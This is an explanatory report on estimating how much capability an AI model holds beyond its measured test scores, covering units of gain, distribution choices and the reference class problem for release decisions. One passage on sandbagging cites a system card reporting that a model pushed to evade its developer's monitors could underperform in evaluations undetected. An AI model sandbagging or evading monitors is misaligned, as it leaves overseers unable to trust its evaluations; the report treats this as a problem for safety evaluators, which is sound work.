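# Choosing reference classes and distribution shapes for unelicited AI capability

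## What unelicited capability is and why past gains are used to estimate it

Unelicited capability is the gap between the score an AI model got on a test and the best score anyone could get from the same model by a later date. Evaluators, who test models for dangerous abilities, also call it headroom or the elicitation gap. It matters because companies and regulators rely on test scores when they decide whether a model is safe to release, and users keep finding better ways to work with a model long after testing ends. Nobody can measure the gap in advance, but one way to estimate it is to look at how much earlier models improved after release and assume the new one will improve in roughly the same way.

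### From training to a test score

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the stages in which companies build general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots and coding assistants. In pre-training, the model learns patterns from a very large collection of text, images or audio. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and produces the *base model*. Developers then refine the base model in post-training, using smaller sets of chosen examples and rewards for good answers. They connect it to other software, such as a chat window or web search, and release it. They can offer it as an online service that they control, or publish its weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, for anyone to download.

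Suppose someone wants a model to plan a week's holiday. Given a request for an itinerary, the base model may continue the text as if the request were a post on a travel forum. *Fine-tuning*, which is further training on a small set of examples, fixes this. The examples here might be a few thousand good itineraries. A *scaffold* is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and a loop of actions. A holiday scaffold would let the model look up train times, keep notes on the budget and try again when a hotel is full. *Inference compute* is the computing used while the model works, often counted in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Drafting twenty itineraries and keeping the best uses more inference compute than drafting one.

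An *enhancement* is any technique that improves a model after its main training without training a new one. Examples include fine-tuning, scaffolds, and even an instruction to list a traveller's constraints before writing a travel plan. *Elicitation* is the work of using enhancements to get the model to show what it can do, such as changing the instructions and tools until it writes a plan that lets the traveller catch every train.

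Evaluators face the same options when they test a model on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks. They have to choose the prompts, tools and budget before they can measure the share of tasks it solves. If the model solves a task, it is capable of that task, but if it fails, it might still succeed under a different set-up. This is why Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, advised evaluators to treat a measured dangerous capability as a lower bound.

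A model's capability can be far above the bound. In an early case study, METR (2024), an organisation that evaluates AI models, ran several versions of OpenAI's GPT-4, all sharing one base model, on 195 tasks such as fixing a server or answering research questions. With a simple scaffold, the base model solved about 5% of the tasks, and the version that OpenAI had post-trained by June 2023 solved about 30%. METR raised that to 38% with better tools and extra inference compute, though this last gain was too small to be statistically significant. The improvement over the base model is somewhat overstated, because METR had spent only a day or two on prompting the base model. Still, an evaluator who had tested only the base model would have greatly underestimated what GPT-4 could do.

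Current models show the same dependence on set-up, unevenly. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, gave recent models from Anthropic and OpenAI far larger token budgets than evaluators normally allow:

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
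| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (programming) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The FrontierMath gain was measured on only twelve problems, with an uncertainty of about 11 points either way. Even so, it contrasts sharply with HealthBench, where a budget about 600 times larger produced almost no gain. On a separate set of hacking exercises, all ten models tested were still improving when they reached the cap of 50 million tokens, so even the scores at that large budget understate what the models can do.

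A benchmark score is a lower bound only on what the model can do on the benchmark's own tasks. It can overstate what the model would do elsewhere, for instance because the training data contained the answers or because the model was optimised for the benchmark. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) points out that any task precise enough to benchmark is also precise enough to optimise for. The same model can have both headroom on the benchmark and a score that overstates its ability elsewhere.

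### Defining the gap

"The best that someone could get" is too vague to estimate until it is clear who the someone is. Let S(e) be the model's score under a set-up e, meaning one particular combination of prompts, tools, fine-tuning and inference compute. Let e₀ be the set-up that the evaluators used, and let E(t, a, b) be all the set-ups that an actor a could put together by date t on a budget b. Then the unelicited capability is

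H(t, a, b) = max S(e) − S(e₀),

where the maximum runs over every e in E(t, a, b). In words: the best performance reachable with this same model, by this date, by this actor, on this budget, minus the measured performance.

H depends on the actor and the budget. A foreign intelligence service with a copy of the weights can try things that a student with a chat window can't. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI must use elicitation that matches the abilities of potential misusers, as the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) notes. The code itself, the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), gives a good example of a stated actor, a group comparable to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals with several months and up to €1 million, although it does so to set security standards against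 break-ins. H can even be negative for a weak enough actor, because the evaluators were better equipped than that actor. For a fixed actor who keeps access to the model, a later date or a bigger budget can only raise H or leave it unchanged.

What counts as a success also depends on the actor's circumstances. McFadyen and colleagues counted a task as solved if any of the model's many submissions was right. That standard suits a hacker, who finds out at once whether a break-in worked, much better than a patient, who cannot tell which of several diagnoses is correct.

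Two other things can raise a later score, and H includes neither. One is a new model. If a company trains a successor from scratch and it scores better, the improvement doesn't show how much capability was left unelicited in the old model. METR left GPT-4 Turbo out of its comparison because it probably had a different base model, so METR could not have attributed any difference to post-training alone.

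The other is *sandbagging*, in which a model deliberately underperforms on a test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that when testers pushed the model to evade OpenAI's monitors, it could underperform in evaluations without detection. A sandbagging model also has more capability than its score suggests, but past gains offer no guide to how much it might conceal, because they came mostly from fixing clumsy prompts, missing tools and small budgets. Evaluators need a separate argument for that. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* similarly distinguishes elicitation that covers what a human adversary could do with the model from elicitation that covers how the model itself might behave differently once in use. By contrast, METR's elicitation guidelines (2024) class ethical refusals with software bugs, as failures that a small amount of fine-tuning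 would probably remove, and on that view they belong in H.

### Why not just elicit more?

The obvious way to find out how much capability remains unelicited in a model is to keep trying to elicit it. Under METR's guidelines, evaluators practise on one set of tasks, find the main causes of failure and fix what they can, at least until they have dealt with the top five. They then run the model on a second set, where they correct only failures that have an easy general fix, such as a bug that cut off the instructions. They leave other failures uncorrected, such as faulty reasoning about a difficult technical idea. METR hoped that an experienced small team could do all this within a month, but warned that the work was labour-intensive and that the resulting estimate might still be too low. It had not tested the procedure in full and called its recommendations informed guesses.

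Testing also uses a lot of computing power. McFadyen and colleagues allowed up to 30 million tokens per attempt at a programming task, and made ten attempts per task with each model.

A bigger obstacle than money is that no finite amount of elicitation proves that nothing is left. A month in which every idea fails is decent evidence that the easy gains are gone, but it isn't evidence about ideas that nobody has had yet. Where extra tokens did not help, McFadyen and colleagues attribute the flat result to their own protocol and leave open whether other tools or scaffolds would have done better. Similarly, METR still expected substantial headroom to remain after its GPT-4 study, although its own efforts had added only eight points.

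Redwood Research argues that a team of a hundred full-time testers can plausibly stand in for any lone terrorist who might misuse a model, since the team has more people and more skill, but that no team can stand in for the whole machine-learning research community over the coming years. The developer can instead forecast, or repeat the tests as techniques improve. Repeating the tests is better where possible, but it only helps if the developer can respond to the results. Once the weights are public, the developer can't withdraw them, so the decision to release them has to rest on a forecast.

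Davidson and colleagues proposed that developers build the forecast into their rules as a safety buffer, so that protective measures start before a model becomes dangerous. Their example was Anthropic, which in 2023 counted a task as passed if the model succeeded one time in ten. Theory offers little help in deciding how wide a buffer should be. Davidson and colleagues left open whether the total gain from enhancements has a ceiling, and the only certain limit, a score of 100%, is no use for setting a buffer. Estimates therefore rely on past gains. METR made its GPT-4 measurements partly to inform such margins. *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*, by Eli and Joel, was an early attempt to project gains from past enhancements, and they described it as containing a lot of guesswork.

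### Turning a record into an estimate

In a hypothetical example of such a forecast, a company's new model solves 33% of a set of hacking tasks. The company has promised not to release any model if there is more than a 5% chance that outsiders will get it above 60%, which here would take a gain of more than 27 points. It has records for ten earlier models, whose scores rose by 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 8, 10, 12, 20 and 30 points in the year after release.

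Before anyone runs further tests on the new model, these ten numbers are the best guide to its headroom. An estimate based on them is a *prior*, a belief held before seeing evidence about the particular case. The prior is a spread of possible gains, some more likely than others, rather than a single number. If the company then spends a month trying hard to elicit more capability and finds no gain, it should shift the spread downwards.

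The *median* gain is 7 points, with half the cases above it and half below. The *mean*, or ordinary average, is higher, at 10 points, because the two largest gains pull it up but hardly affect the median. Neither is much use for a safety decision, since a buffer of 7 points would have been too small for half of the earlier models. The company's promise concerns the *95th percentile*, the gain that only one model in twenty would exceed. Ten cases are too few to give that number directly, so the company has to fit a curve to them and read it off the curve.

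It therefore has to choose which past cases to count, which distribution to fit and how long a period to cover. Start with all ten cases, the familiar bell curve and one year, and then change one choice at a time:

| Choice | 95th percentile of the gain | Resulting score | Release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten cases, bell curve, one year | 24 points | 57% | Yes |
| Only the six models tested with tools (gains of 6, 8, 10, 12, 20 and 30) | 29 points | 62% | No |
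| A lognormal curve, in which the logarithm of the gain follows the bell curve | 29 points | 62% | No |
| Two years, if each gain grows by a quarter in the second year | 31 points | 64% | No |

The model is the same in every row. Dropping four cases seems sensible if the new model will have tools, but someone could argue that six cases are too few to fit a distribution to. Statisticians and philosophers call this the reference class problem. The lognormal curve gives rare large gains a higher probability, and ten data points are too few to show whether it should. The last choice depends partly on the exposure window, which is the time until the company can next revise its decision. If the company could withdraw the model after three months, and a third of the year's gains had arrived by then, even the lognormal estimate would fall below 10 points and the release could go ahead.

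The example also assumes that a ten-point gain means the same thing for every model, which may not be true. Moving from 5% to 15% triples a score, while moving from 85% to 95% removes two thirds of the failures. For this reason, some researchers prefer other units, such as compute-equivalent gain, which measures an improvement by the increase in training compute that would have had the same effect.

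## Units for measuring a gain

The company in the example has a model that solves 33% of its hacking tasks, and the company's limit is 60%. Suppose one of its earlier models went from 5% to 15% in the year after release. If the new model gains the same ten percentage points, it will reach 43%, well below the limit. But the earlier model also multiplied its odds of solving a task by about 3.4, from 5:95 to 15:85. If the new model's odds rise by the same factor, it will reach 62% and exceed the limit.

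The shape of a distribution of gains also depends on the unit. Suppose the company thinks next year's enhancements are equally likely to be equivalent to no increase, a tenfold increase or a hundredfold increase in training compute. In orders of magnitude (factors of ten), the gains are 0, 1 and 2, which is symmetrical. As multiples, they are 1, 10 and 100, and the mean of 37 is far above the median of 10. If a model that now scores 85% would score 85%, 94% or 98% under those three outcomes, the gains are 0, 9 and 13 points, with the longer tail on the side of the small gains. The question of whether gains are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values are common, therefore only makes sense once someone has chosen a unit.

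### Percentage points and logits

The gain in percentage points is p₁ − p₀, the success rate after the enhancement minus the rate before. On a fixed set of 200 tasks, a gain of ten points always means twenty more tasks solved. Calculating the gain requires no model of how AI progress works, and a limit such as 60% needs no conversion.

Percentage points are a poor unit for gains near the ends of the scale. A model at 95% can gain at most five points, so a record of strong models will contain only small gains, however good the enhancements were. A bell curve based on weaker models' gains can predict a score of 110% for a strong model.

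The *logit* of a success rate p is ln(p/(1 − p)), the natural logarithm of the odds. A gain in logits is logit(p₁) − logit(p₀). Going from 50% to 60% raises the odds from 1 to 1.5, a gain of ln 1.5, or about 0.41 logits. Going from 90% to 95% raises them from 9 to 19, a gain of ln(19/9), or about 0.75 logits. In logits, the five-point gain is therefore nearly twice as large as the ten-point gain. Equal gains in logits multiply the odds by the same factor, and a forecast in logits always converts back to a score between 0% and 100%.

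Some evidence suggests that this stretching is about right. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown et al., 2026) reviews studies in which benchmark scores follow an S-shaped curve against the logarithm of training compute. If the curve is logistic, every tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of logits. The paper also derives a similar curve from a simple model in which an answer is right only if every token in it is right. In that model, going from 90% to 95%, which halves the error rate, takes roughly 90 times as much training compute, while going from 50% to 60% takes only about 7 times as much. If that model is right, even logits slightly understate how hard the last few points are to gain.

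Logits also cause problems near 0% and 100%. Scores of exactly 0% or 100% have no finite logit, and close to 100% a single task can dominate the measured gain. On a test of 100 tasks, going from 98 to 99 is a gain of 0.70 logits, about the same as going from 50 to 67. If two of the tasks are broken, no model can score above 98, and logits will greatly magnify any change in score just below that ceiling.

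### Calculating a compute-equivalent gain

Points and logits both describe the score. Compute-equivalent gain (CEG) describes how much more training would have produced the same score. Davidson and colleagues set out the calculation in four steps:

1. Measure the performance p of a model trained with compute C, without the enhancement.
2. Measure the performance p* of a model trained with the same compute C, with the enhancement.
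3. Estimate the training compute C′ that a model without the enhancement would need to reach p*.
4. Divide: CEG = C′/C.

All the training should be compute-optimal, meaning that no training run with less compute would have reached the same performance. The calculation holds performance constant and compares the training compute used to reach it.

The third step is the hard one. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments, so they had to get C′ from other people's results, mainly by two methods.

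The first gives a lower bound. Cobbe and colleagues (2021) tested two sizes of GPT-3 on mathematical word problems. They fine-tuned a *verifier*, a model that estimates how likely a proposed solution is to be correct. The smaller model, with 6 billion parameters (weights), wrote 100 solutions to each problem and submitted the one that the verifier rated highest. It beat a 175-billion-parameter model without a verifier. Both had trained on the same amount of text, so the ratio of their training compute is roughly the ratio of their sizes. Davidson and colleagues put this ratio at 26, which implies that the smaller model had 6.7 billion parameters before rounding. The larger model did worse despite using 26 times the training compute, so the CEG is more than 26.

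A bound like this depends on which models exist. Google's PaLM models came in sizes of 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters, so comparisons between them can only give bounds of about 8, 9 or 67. A distribution fitted to such numbers partly reflects Google's choice of model sizes.

The second method gives a point estimate. Lightman and colleagues (2023) trained a better verifier by having people check every step of a solution instead of only checking the final answer, which raised accuracy by about 8 points. With the older kind of verifier, a model with roughly 200 times more training compute had scored 72%, against 52% for the smaller one, a difference of 20 points. If performance rises in a straight line with the logarithm of compute, then 8 points is 8/20 of the way to a factor of 200:

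CEG = 200^(8/20) ≈ 8.

That line is drawn through two data points, and the CEG is very sensitive to them. If the larger model had scored 62% instead of 72%, the same eight-point improvement would have had a CEG of 200^(8/10), or about 69.

With more data, one can fit a curve f that gives performance for any amount of compute, and calculate f⁻¹(p*)/C. In 2025, Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* used an S-shaped curve to do this for models trained to reason at length before answering. It estimated a gain of about 9 for OpenAI's o1 relative to GPT-4o on a set of difficult science questions. Estimates across models and benchmarks ranged from 1 to 100, with a central value of around 10. Epoch AI had to guess which older model each reasoning model was built on, because the companies don't disclose this.

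### Is CEG a common currency?

The argument for CEG is that ten points on a mathematics test and ten points on a general knowledge test are not comparable, but training compute improves performance at almost everything, so both gains should be measurable in compute. However, the amount of compute equivalent to a given number of points varies enormously.

Suppose each tenfold increase in training compute adds b logits to a model's score on some benchmark. Then

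log₁₀ CEG = (gain in logits)/b.

Eli and Joel fitted a curve to HumanEval, a programming benchmark, with a slope b of about 1.16. On that curve, an improvement from 50% to 60% has a compute-equivalent gain (CEG) of 2.2. On a benchmark where b is 0.1, the same improvement has a CEG of more than 11,000. The CEG is larger because more training compute barely raises the score on that benchmark, not because the enhancement is better.

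As b approaches zero, CEG goes to infinity. If larger models do worse, b is negative, and the formula can make an improvement look like a loss. Davidson and colleagues found this on Aqua, a set of algebra problems on which a 175-billion-parameter model did worse than a 52-billion-parameter one. Asking the larger model to reason step by step raised its score by more than ten points, but they calculated a CEG of 0.05, equivalent to losing 95% of the training compute. They called this estimate meaningless, and they also found some of their log-linear estimates for mathematics implausibly high. Epoch AI points out that very large values also describe training runs for which nobody has enough data.

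CEG can also depend on the size of the model. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) models capability as a straight line against the logarithm of training compute. An innovation that raises the whole line equally has the same CEG at every scale, but one that makes the line steeper has a higher CEG for larger models. When the line gets steeper, there are two defensible ways to calculate the CEG for a single model. Suppose a plain model scores 1 unit for each order of magnitude of compute above some starting point, and an enhanced one scores 1.5. Two orders of magnitude up, the enhanced model scores 3. A plain model would need three orders of magnitude to match that, so the CEG is 10. Alternatively, we can measure how much compute the enhancement saves in reaching the plain model's score of 2, which gives a factor of only 4.6. Davidson and colleagues chose the first definition but accepted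 that the second was equally valid.

The best measurements of this effect come from changes to training itself, which are not enhancements in this report's sense. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) compares the transformer, the design behind current language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The transformer was 7.9 times more efficient at a modest level of accuracy and 29 times more efficient at a higher one. The paper also shows how the choice of baseline can create an apparent trend. Its example is a series of ever larger models that all use a technique making them twice as efficient as an ordinary transformer at every size. Progress across the series is zero when measured against ordinary transformers but 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, purely because the models are growing.

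That is a serious problem for forecasting headroom, since a released model's size is fixed. It is less clear whether enhancements behave the same way. Step-by-step reasoning has usually helped larger models more, but Eli and Joel cite a statement by OpenAI that GPT-4 gained less from fine-tuning than GPT-3.5 did. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) adds that researchers may have found methods that favour large scale because they were scaling up at the time. People limited to one released model would presumably look for methods that suit its size.

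The third objection, and the most damaging for safety work, is that some tasks are impossible for any bare model, so C′ does not exist for them. Eli and Joel give the example of a hypothetical GPT-6 without internet access, which would struggle to beat GPT-4 with access at tasks that require online actions. Many hacking tasks are like this. Davidson and colleagues suggested comparing one scaffold with another instead, but found little data for this.

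Eli and Joel tentatively recommended that future work follow trends in raw performance, especially over long periods. Once compute has grown by several orders of magnitude, it is unclear whether "the same training with more compute" means only adding chips or also includes the adjustments any sensible developer would make along the way.

There is still a decent case for keeping CEG as a rough measure. Raw scores from different tests can't be combined directly in one record, and splitting the already short records by test would make them shorter still. The worst failures are also easy to spot and exclude, because they occur on benchmarks where the scores of plain models stay flat or fall as training compute increases. Davidson and colleagues argue that the remaining estimates are individually noisy but informative in aggregate, and that enhancements are often worth one or two orders of magnitude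 of training compute. Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* offers a guess, with huge error bars, that one order of magnitude adds slightly more than one standard deviation of ability within a human profession, plus some extra speed and more copies. One standard deviation takes a median professional to about the 84th percentile. But that guess concerns general progress, and a CEG of 10 on one benchmark may mean much less.

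CEG is therefore good enough to tell a factor of 2 from a factor of 100 on benchmarks where training compute clearly helps, but it is too unreliable to set the 95th percentile of a safety buffer, because the most extreme values are the most likely to come from a flat baseline.

### Length of task completed

A different approach is to ask how long a task the model can manage. METR calls this the *time horizon*. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the length is the time a human expert needs, and has nothing to do with how long the AI takes. METR fits a logistic curve to the model's successes and failures, which one can write as

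logit(p) = β(ln h − ln t),

where t is the human time for a task, p is the model's chance of success, and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The model succeeds half the time when t = h, so h is its 50% time horizon. The gain from an enhancement is the ratio h₁/h₀. This holds the success rate constant and lets the difficulty of the task vary.

Fogelson and colleagues give a simple reason why horizons grow by multiplication. If a task has n steps and the model fails each one independently with probability ε, it completes the whole task with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ. The longest task that it completes at a success rate of q then has about −ln(q)/ε steps, so halving the errors doubles the length. Suppose an enhancement cuts a model's errors from one step in 100 to one in 200:

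| Steps in the task | Success before | Success after | Gain in points | Gain in logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 95% | 5 | 0.7 |
| 69 | 50% | 71% | 21 | 0.9 |
| 500 | 0.7% | 8.2% | 7.5 | 2.6 |

The same enhancement looks small, large or enormous depending on the tasks and the unit, while the horizon doubles from 69 steps to about 138. This is a strong argument for measuring gains by horizon when tasks resemble long chains of steps.

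The measurements are rough. One of the method's creators, writing for METR (2026), estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to over 20 hours. Horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software. When METR (2026) revised its task set, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, though the models had not changed. METR also warned that measurements above 16 hours on the revised set were unreliable. Later that year, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that capabilities relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure.

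Ratios of time horizons are safer to use than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that a systematic error in the human task times could move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But if the error is the same for every task, it cancels out in the ratio of a model's horizons before and after an enhancement.

A subtler fault is that the curve has only two parameters, which ties together the horizons at 20%, 50% and 80% success. As METR acknowledges, better performance on the hardest tasks can lower the 80% horizon. An enhancement that helped only with very long tasks could therefore make the model appear less reliable on short ones.

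### Cost at equal accuracy

The last unit is money. Let K(q) be the lowest cost per task at which a model reaches accuracy q. The gain at constant accuracy is K₀(q)/K₁(q), the cost before divided by the cost after.

Counting running costs can reverse the verdict on an enhancement. The verifier had a CEG of more than 26, but writing and rating 100 solutions made each problem 200 times more expensive to run. A model 26 times larger costs roughly 26 times more to run, so the small model with the verifier cost nearly eight times more per problem than the large model it beat. (It might have matched the large model with fewer than 100 solutions, so the difference in cost at equal accuracy is probably smaller.) The verifier is worth using for someone who can't afford to train a large model and has a few important problems to solve, but not for someone with millions of easy ones.

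For anyone who can check the results and try again, the relevant figure is the average cost per success. If attempts are independent, this is c/p, where c is the cost of one attempt and p is the success rate. At $2 an attempt, a hacker whose model succeeds 5% of the time pays $40 per break-in on average. Raising the success rate to 10%, a gain of only five percentage points, halves that average to $20.

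Cost cannot measure a gain when the old set-up could not reach the required accuracy at any price, because K₀(q) is then infinite. Prices also fall for reasons unrelated to elicitation. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes an estimate by Gundlach and colleagues that efficiency improved about threefold a year, even after they looked only at open models, to limit the effect of competition, and divided out the falling price of hardware. But that trend includes new models, so it would overstate the gains users get from an old one.

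### Matching the unit to the threshold

If the danger threshold is a score on a particular test, as in the company's case, it makes sense to convert past gains to logits, fit the distribution to those, and convert the forecast back to a score. The company's model would have to gain 1.11 logits to get from 33% to 60%. Percentage points are fine for reporting the result, and also for fitting the distribution if all the past models started from about the same score.

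A threshold may describe a job, such as a network break-in that would take an expert a week. Time horizon is the best unit for such a threshold, provided it is measured at the success rate the attacker needs. An attacker who can retry unnoticed may accept 50% or much less, but one who gets a single chance may need 99%. METR says it cannot measure horizons at that level without far more and better tasks.

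Cost is the right unit when the concern is who could afford the capability, for instance whether a small gang will soon be able to pay for an attack that now takes a government's budget. Compute-equivalent gain (CEG) is most useful when a rule is written in terms of training compute. If the rule covers models trained with more than a certain amount of compute, a model trained with a tenth of that amount and enhanced by a CEG of 10 performs like a model at the threshold, at least on the tasks used to estimate the CEG.

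The choice of unit also depends on whether the harm levels off. Fogelson and colleagues argue that for some capabilities, such as guiding a novice through the key steps of making a weapon, most of the harm may come once a model can do it reliably. A success rate, which can't exceed 100%, works well for these capabilities. But when harm keeps growing with the number of targets or the speed of attack, a model with a 99% success rate can still become far more dangerous, and only a unit without a ceiling can measure the change.

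## What makes past cases comparable

After choosing a unit, the company has to decide which past gains to count. Its new model can be grouped with the company's earlier models, models tested with tools, models released this year, or models whose weights are about to become public. The average gain may differ between these groups. In the company's own record, leaving out the four models tested without tools changed the decision from release to refusal.

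### One case, many classes

This is the *reference class problem*, which the English logician John Venn described in 1866. Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, illustrate it with a puzzle about gatecrashers. Alfred, a Canadian former Boy Scout, went to a rodeo where 99% of the people failed to pay. Only 10% of the former Boy Scouts there failed to pay, and 33% of the Canadians. The probability that Alfred sneaked in is 99%, 10% or 33%, depending on the group one puts him in.

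The philosopher Hans Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. That rules out the crowd's 99%, since the scouts and the Canadians are both narrower groups within the crowd. But his rule gives no way to choose between the two, because neither group contains the other and Alfred is the only person in both. Narrowing the class further doesn't help, because the only person who matches Alfred in every respect is Alfred, just as the only model with exactly the new model's weights is the new model.

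Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argued that the problem arises not only for people who define probability as a frequency but also, in different versions, for the other main accounts of probability. If the company said that its 5% was just a degree of belief, for instance, it would still need grounds for that belief about headroom, and choosing them would raise the same problem. *The reference class problem and probabilities in the individual case* (2023) likewise argues that the real difficulty is working out which objective considerations should constrain such beliefs.

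Roth and Tolbert do offer a solution for people who make many predictions. Suppose a hospital has two statistical models of which patients will be readmitted, and the models often disagree. They can't both be right on average about the patients to whom one gives a clearly higher probability than the other, so the hospital can use data on that group to identify at least one model that is wrong and correct it. After enough rounds, the models nearly always agree. In Roth and Tolbert's illustration, this takes up to about 34,000 cases. A hospital system can find that many patients, but nobody has 34,000 released AI models. For a single prediction, Roth and Tolbert accept that statistics alone can't settle the disagreement.

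### The outside view

Psychologists worried instead that people don't use reference classes at all. In *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, Kahneman and Lovallo (1993) argued that decision makers tend to treat every problem as unique and neglect statistics from past cases.

*From Nobel Prize to project management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) retells a case that Daniel Kahneman saw firsthand. A team writing a school curriculum in Israel guessed that the job would take 18 to 30 months. When asked how similar teams had fared, the team's expert said that about 40% had given up and the rest had taken seven to ten years. The team carried on and finished in eight years. Guessing from the details of the project is the *inside view*, and starting from similar past cases is the *outside view*. Kahneman later wrote in McKinsey Quarterly that the accuracy of the outside view here was a fluke. He claimed only that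 a properly chosen reference class shows roughly where the answer lies.

Flyvbjerg, who studies large construction projects, turned the outside view into a procedure. The forecaster chooses a class of similar past projects, works out the distribution of their results, and places the new project in that distribution. He argued that this bypasses both optimism and deliberate lying, because nobody has to imagine how the project will go.

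Someone has to choose the reference class, and the choice changes the forecast. In Flyvbjerg's data, costs exceeded forecasts by an average of 44.7% for rail projects and 33.8% for bridges and tunnels, with standard deviations of 38.4 and 62.4 points. A railway tunnel with a budget of £100 million should therefore cost about £145 million as a rail project but about £134 million as a tunnel, so a promoter who wants it built has a reason to class it as a tunnel. But tunnel overruns also vary more, so the tunnel class calls for a larger safety margin. If overruns followed a bell curve (Flyvbjerg found that they don't, so this is rough), one rail project in twenty would exceed £208 million, while one tunnel in twenty would exceed £236 million.

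An AI company that wants to release a model is as free as the promoter to choose its reference class, and so is a critic who wants to stop the release. Forecasters call the resulting exchange of rival classes "reference class tennis". LessWrong's *inside outside view* page notes that people now use the term "outside view" loosely, so using it doesn't guarantee much. One safeguard is to fix the class before looking at the gains and to publish the answers for other plausible classes as well.

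Another way is to choose by formula. A University of Kent blog post describes a proposal by E. K. Cheng (2009) for courts to choose between reference classes using Akaike's Information Criterion, which scores a statistical model on how well it fits the data, with a penalty for every extra number it has to estimate. For the company's ten models, using bell curves of equal spread, separating the six tested with tools from the other four scores about 3 points better than grouping all ten together. The usual correction for small samples cuts the margin to less than 1 point, which is little reason to prefer separating them. A formula keeps people from picking the class they like, but ten cases are too few for it to give a firm answer.

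### Four premises

Spelled out, the argument from past gains to the next one has four premises:

1. The past gains measure the same quantity as the one the company wants to forecast.
2. The coming year will produce gains much as past years did.
3. Nobody selected the recorded gains for being large or small.
4. The new model is exchangeable with the past ones, which roughly means that the company has no reason to expect a larger or smaller gain from it than from any of them.

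If all four hold, the past gains are a fair guide to the range of possible gains for the new model, but none of them holds exactly.

Past cases are more comparable when they measure the quantity being forecast. The company wants to forecast its total gain over a year, and its own record consists of such gains. Most published gains are different, because a paper typically adds one enhancement to a model that lacked it and reports the difference. The company's evaluators already used the well-known enhancements, so the company has already had part of the published gain, which makes the published figure too high as a forecast. But next year may bring five enhancements, which would make the figure for a single one too low. There is no reason to think that these errors cancel.

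Eli and Joel tried to estimate the combined gain from several enhancements by guessing how much each one adds to those before it. They put the gain from worked examples in the prompt at a factor of 26 and the gain from step-by-step reasoning at a factor of 3, but the gain from both together at 45 rather than the product, 78. It would be better to measure the combined gain directly, by running an old model with the best set-up available today and comparing the result with the score its evaluators reported at the time. This is possible as long as someone still has the weights.

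Past enhancements are a good guide to the future only if new ones keep coming. Davidson and colleagues suspect that some enhancements are one-time gains. Once people know that they can generate many answers and submit the most common one, there may not be a much better way to choose among answers. A record full of such discoveries would overstate what is left to find. But Davidson and colleagues also list several enhancements that improved on earlier ones, such as the step-by-step verifier, and even a one-time gain is evidence that such discoveries happen. The record is too short to show whether they will continue, since the earliest enhancement on Eli and Joel's list dates from May 2020. Flyvbjerg, by contrast, had 70 years of construction costs, over which forecasts had become no more accurate, so he had good reason to expect more of the same.

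Flyvbjerg also concedes that the outside view can miss outcomes more extreme than any precedent, and that choosing a class is harder when the technology is unfamiliar. The company can at least rely less on this premise by keeping the exposure window short and adding new cases to its record as they come in.

### How selection distorts the record

Researchers mostly publish enhancements that work, and they have an incentive to test them where they work best. Davidson and colleagues point out a second source of selection in a record of compute-equivalent gains (CEGs). A CEG can be calculated only if a paper includes larger models for comparison, and researchers are more likely to include them when the comparison makes their method look good.

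Suppose an enhancement gives an average gain of 0.8 orders of magnitude, with a standard deviation of 0.4 across benchmarks, and its inventors try five benchmarks and report the best result. The best of five draws from a bell curve is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, so the reported gain will average about 1.27 orders of magnitude, or roughly eighteenfold instead of sixfold. The reported gains will also have a standard deviation of only 0.27, so the record will look more consistent than it should.

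Eli and Joel corrected for this by hand. They named five important types of task and reduced the gain of any enhancement that helped with only some of them. WebGPT, a version of GPT-3 that can browse the web, had a CEG above 220 on one test of truthful answers. They settled on 20 for question answering in general, counted question answering as two fifths of what matters, and arrived at 8 for an average task. They call the adjustment ad hoc, and the result also depends on whether the fraction is applied to the gain or to its logarithm. Taking two fifths of the logarithm of 20 gives a gain of 3.3 instead of 8.

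Later tests can find a much smaller gain than the one first published. The original paper on step-by-step prompting implied a CEG above 9 on many benchmarks, while Eli and Joel got about 1.5 on several tasks from a more recent study. Selection may not be the main reason for the difference, because Davidson and colleagues attribute it to the comparison model. That model, the largest version of PaLM, had too little training for its size, which made extra compute look less useful than it is and step-by-step prompting look more useful.

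Recording only the best method for each task is harmless, because the definition of unelicited capability takes the best result over every available set-up, and a hacker will use whichever method works best on the target. But the company's danger threshold fixes the tasks in advance, so recording only the task on which each method did best measures the wrong thing. This is a good reason to run controlled tests, with and without the enhancement, on benchmarks specified beforehand, as Davidson and colleagues advise.

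### Old models and undisclosed settings

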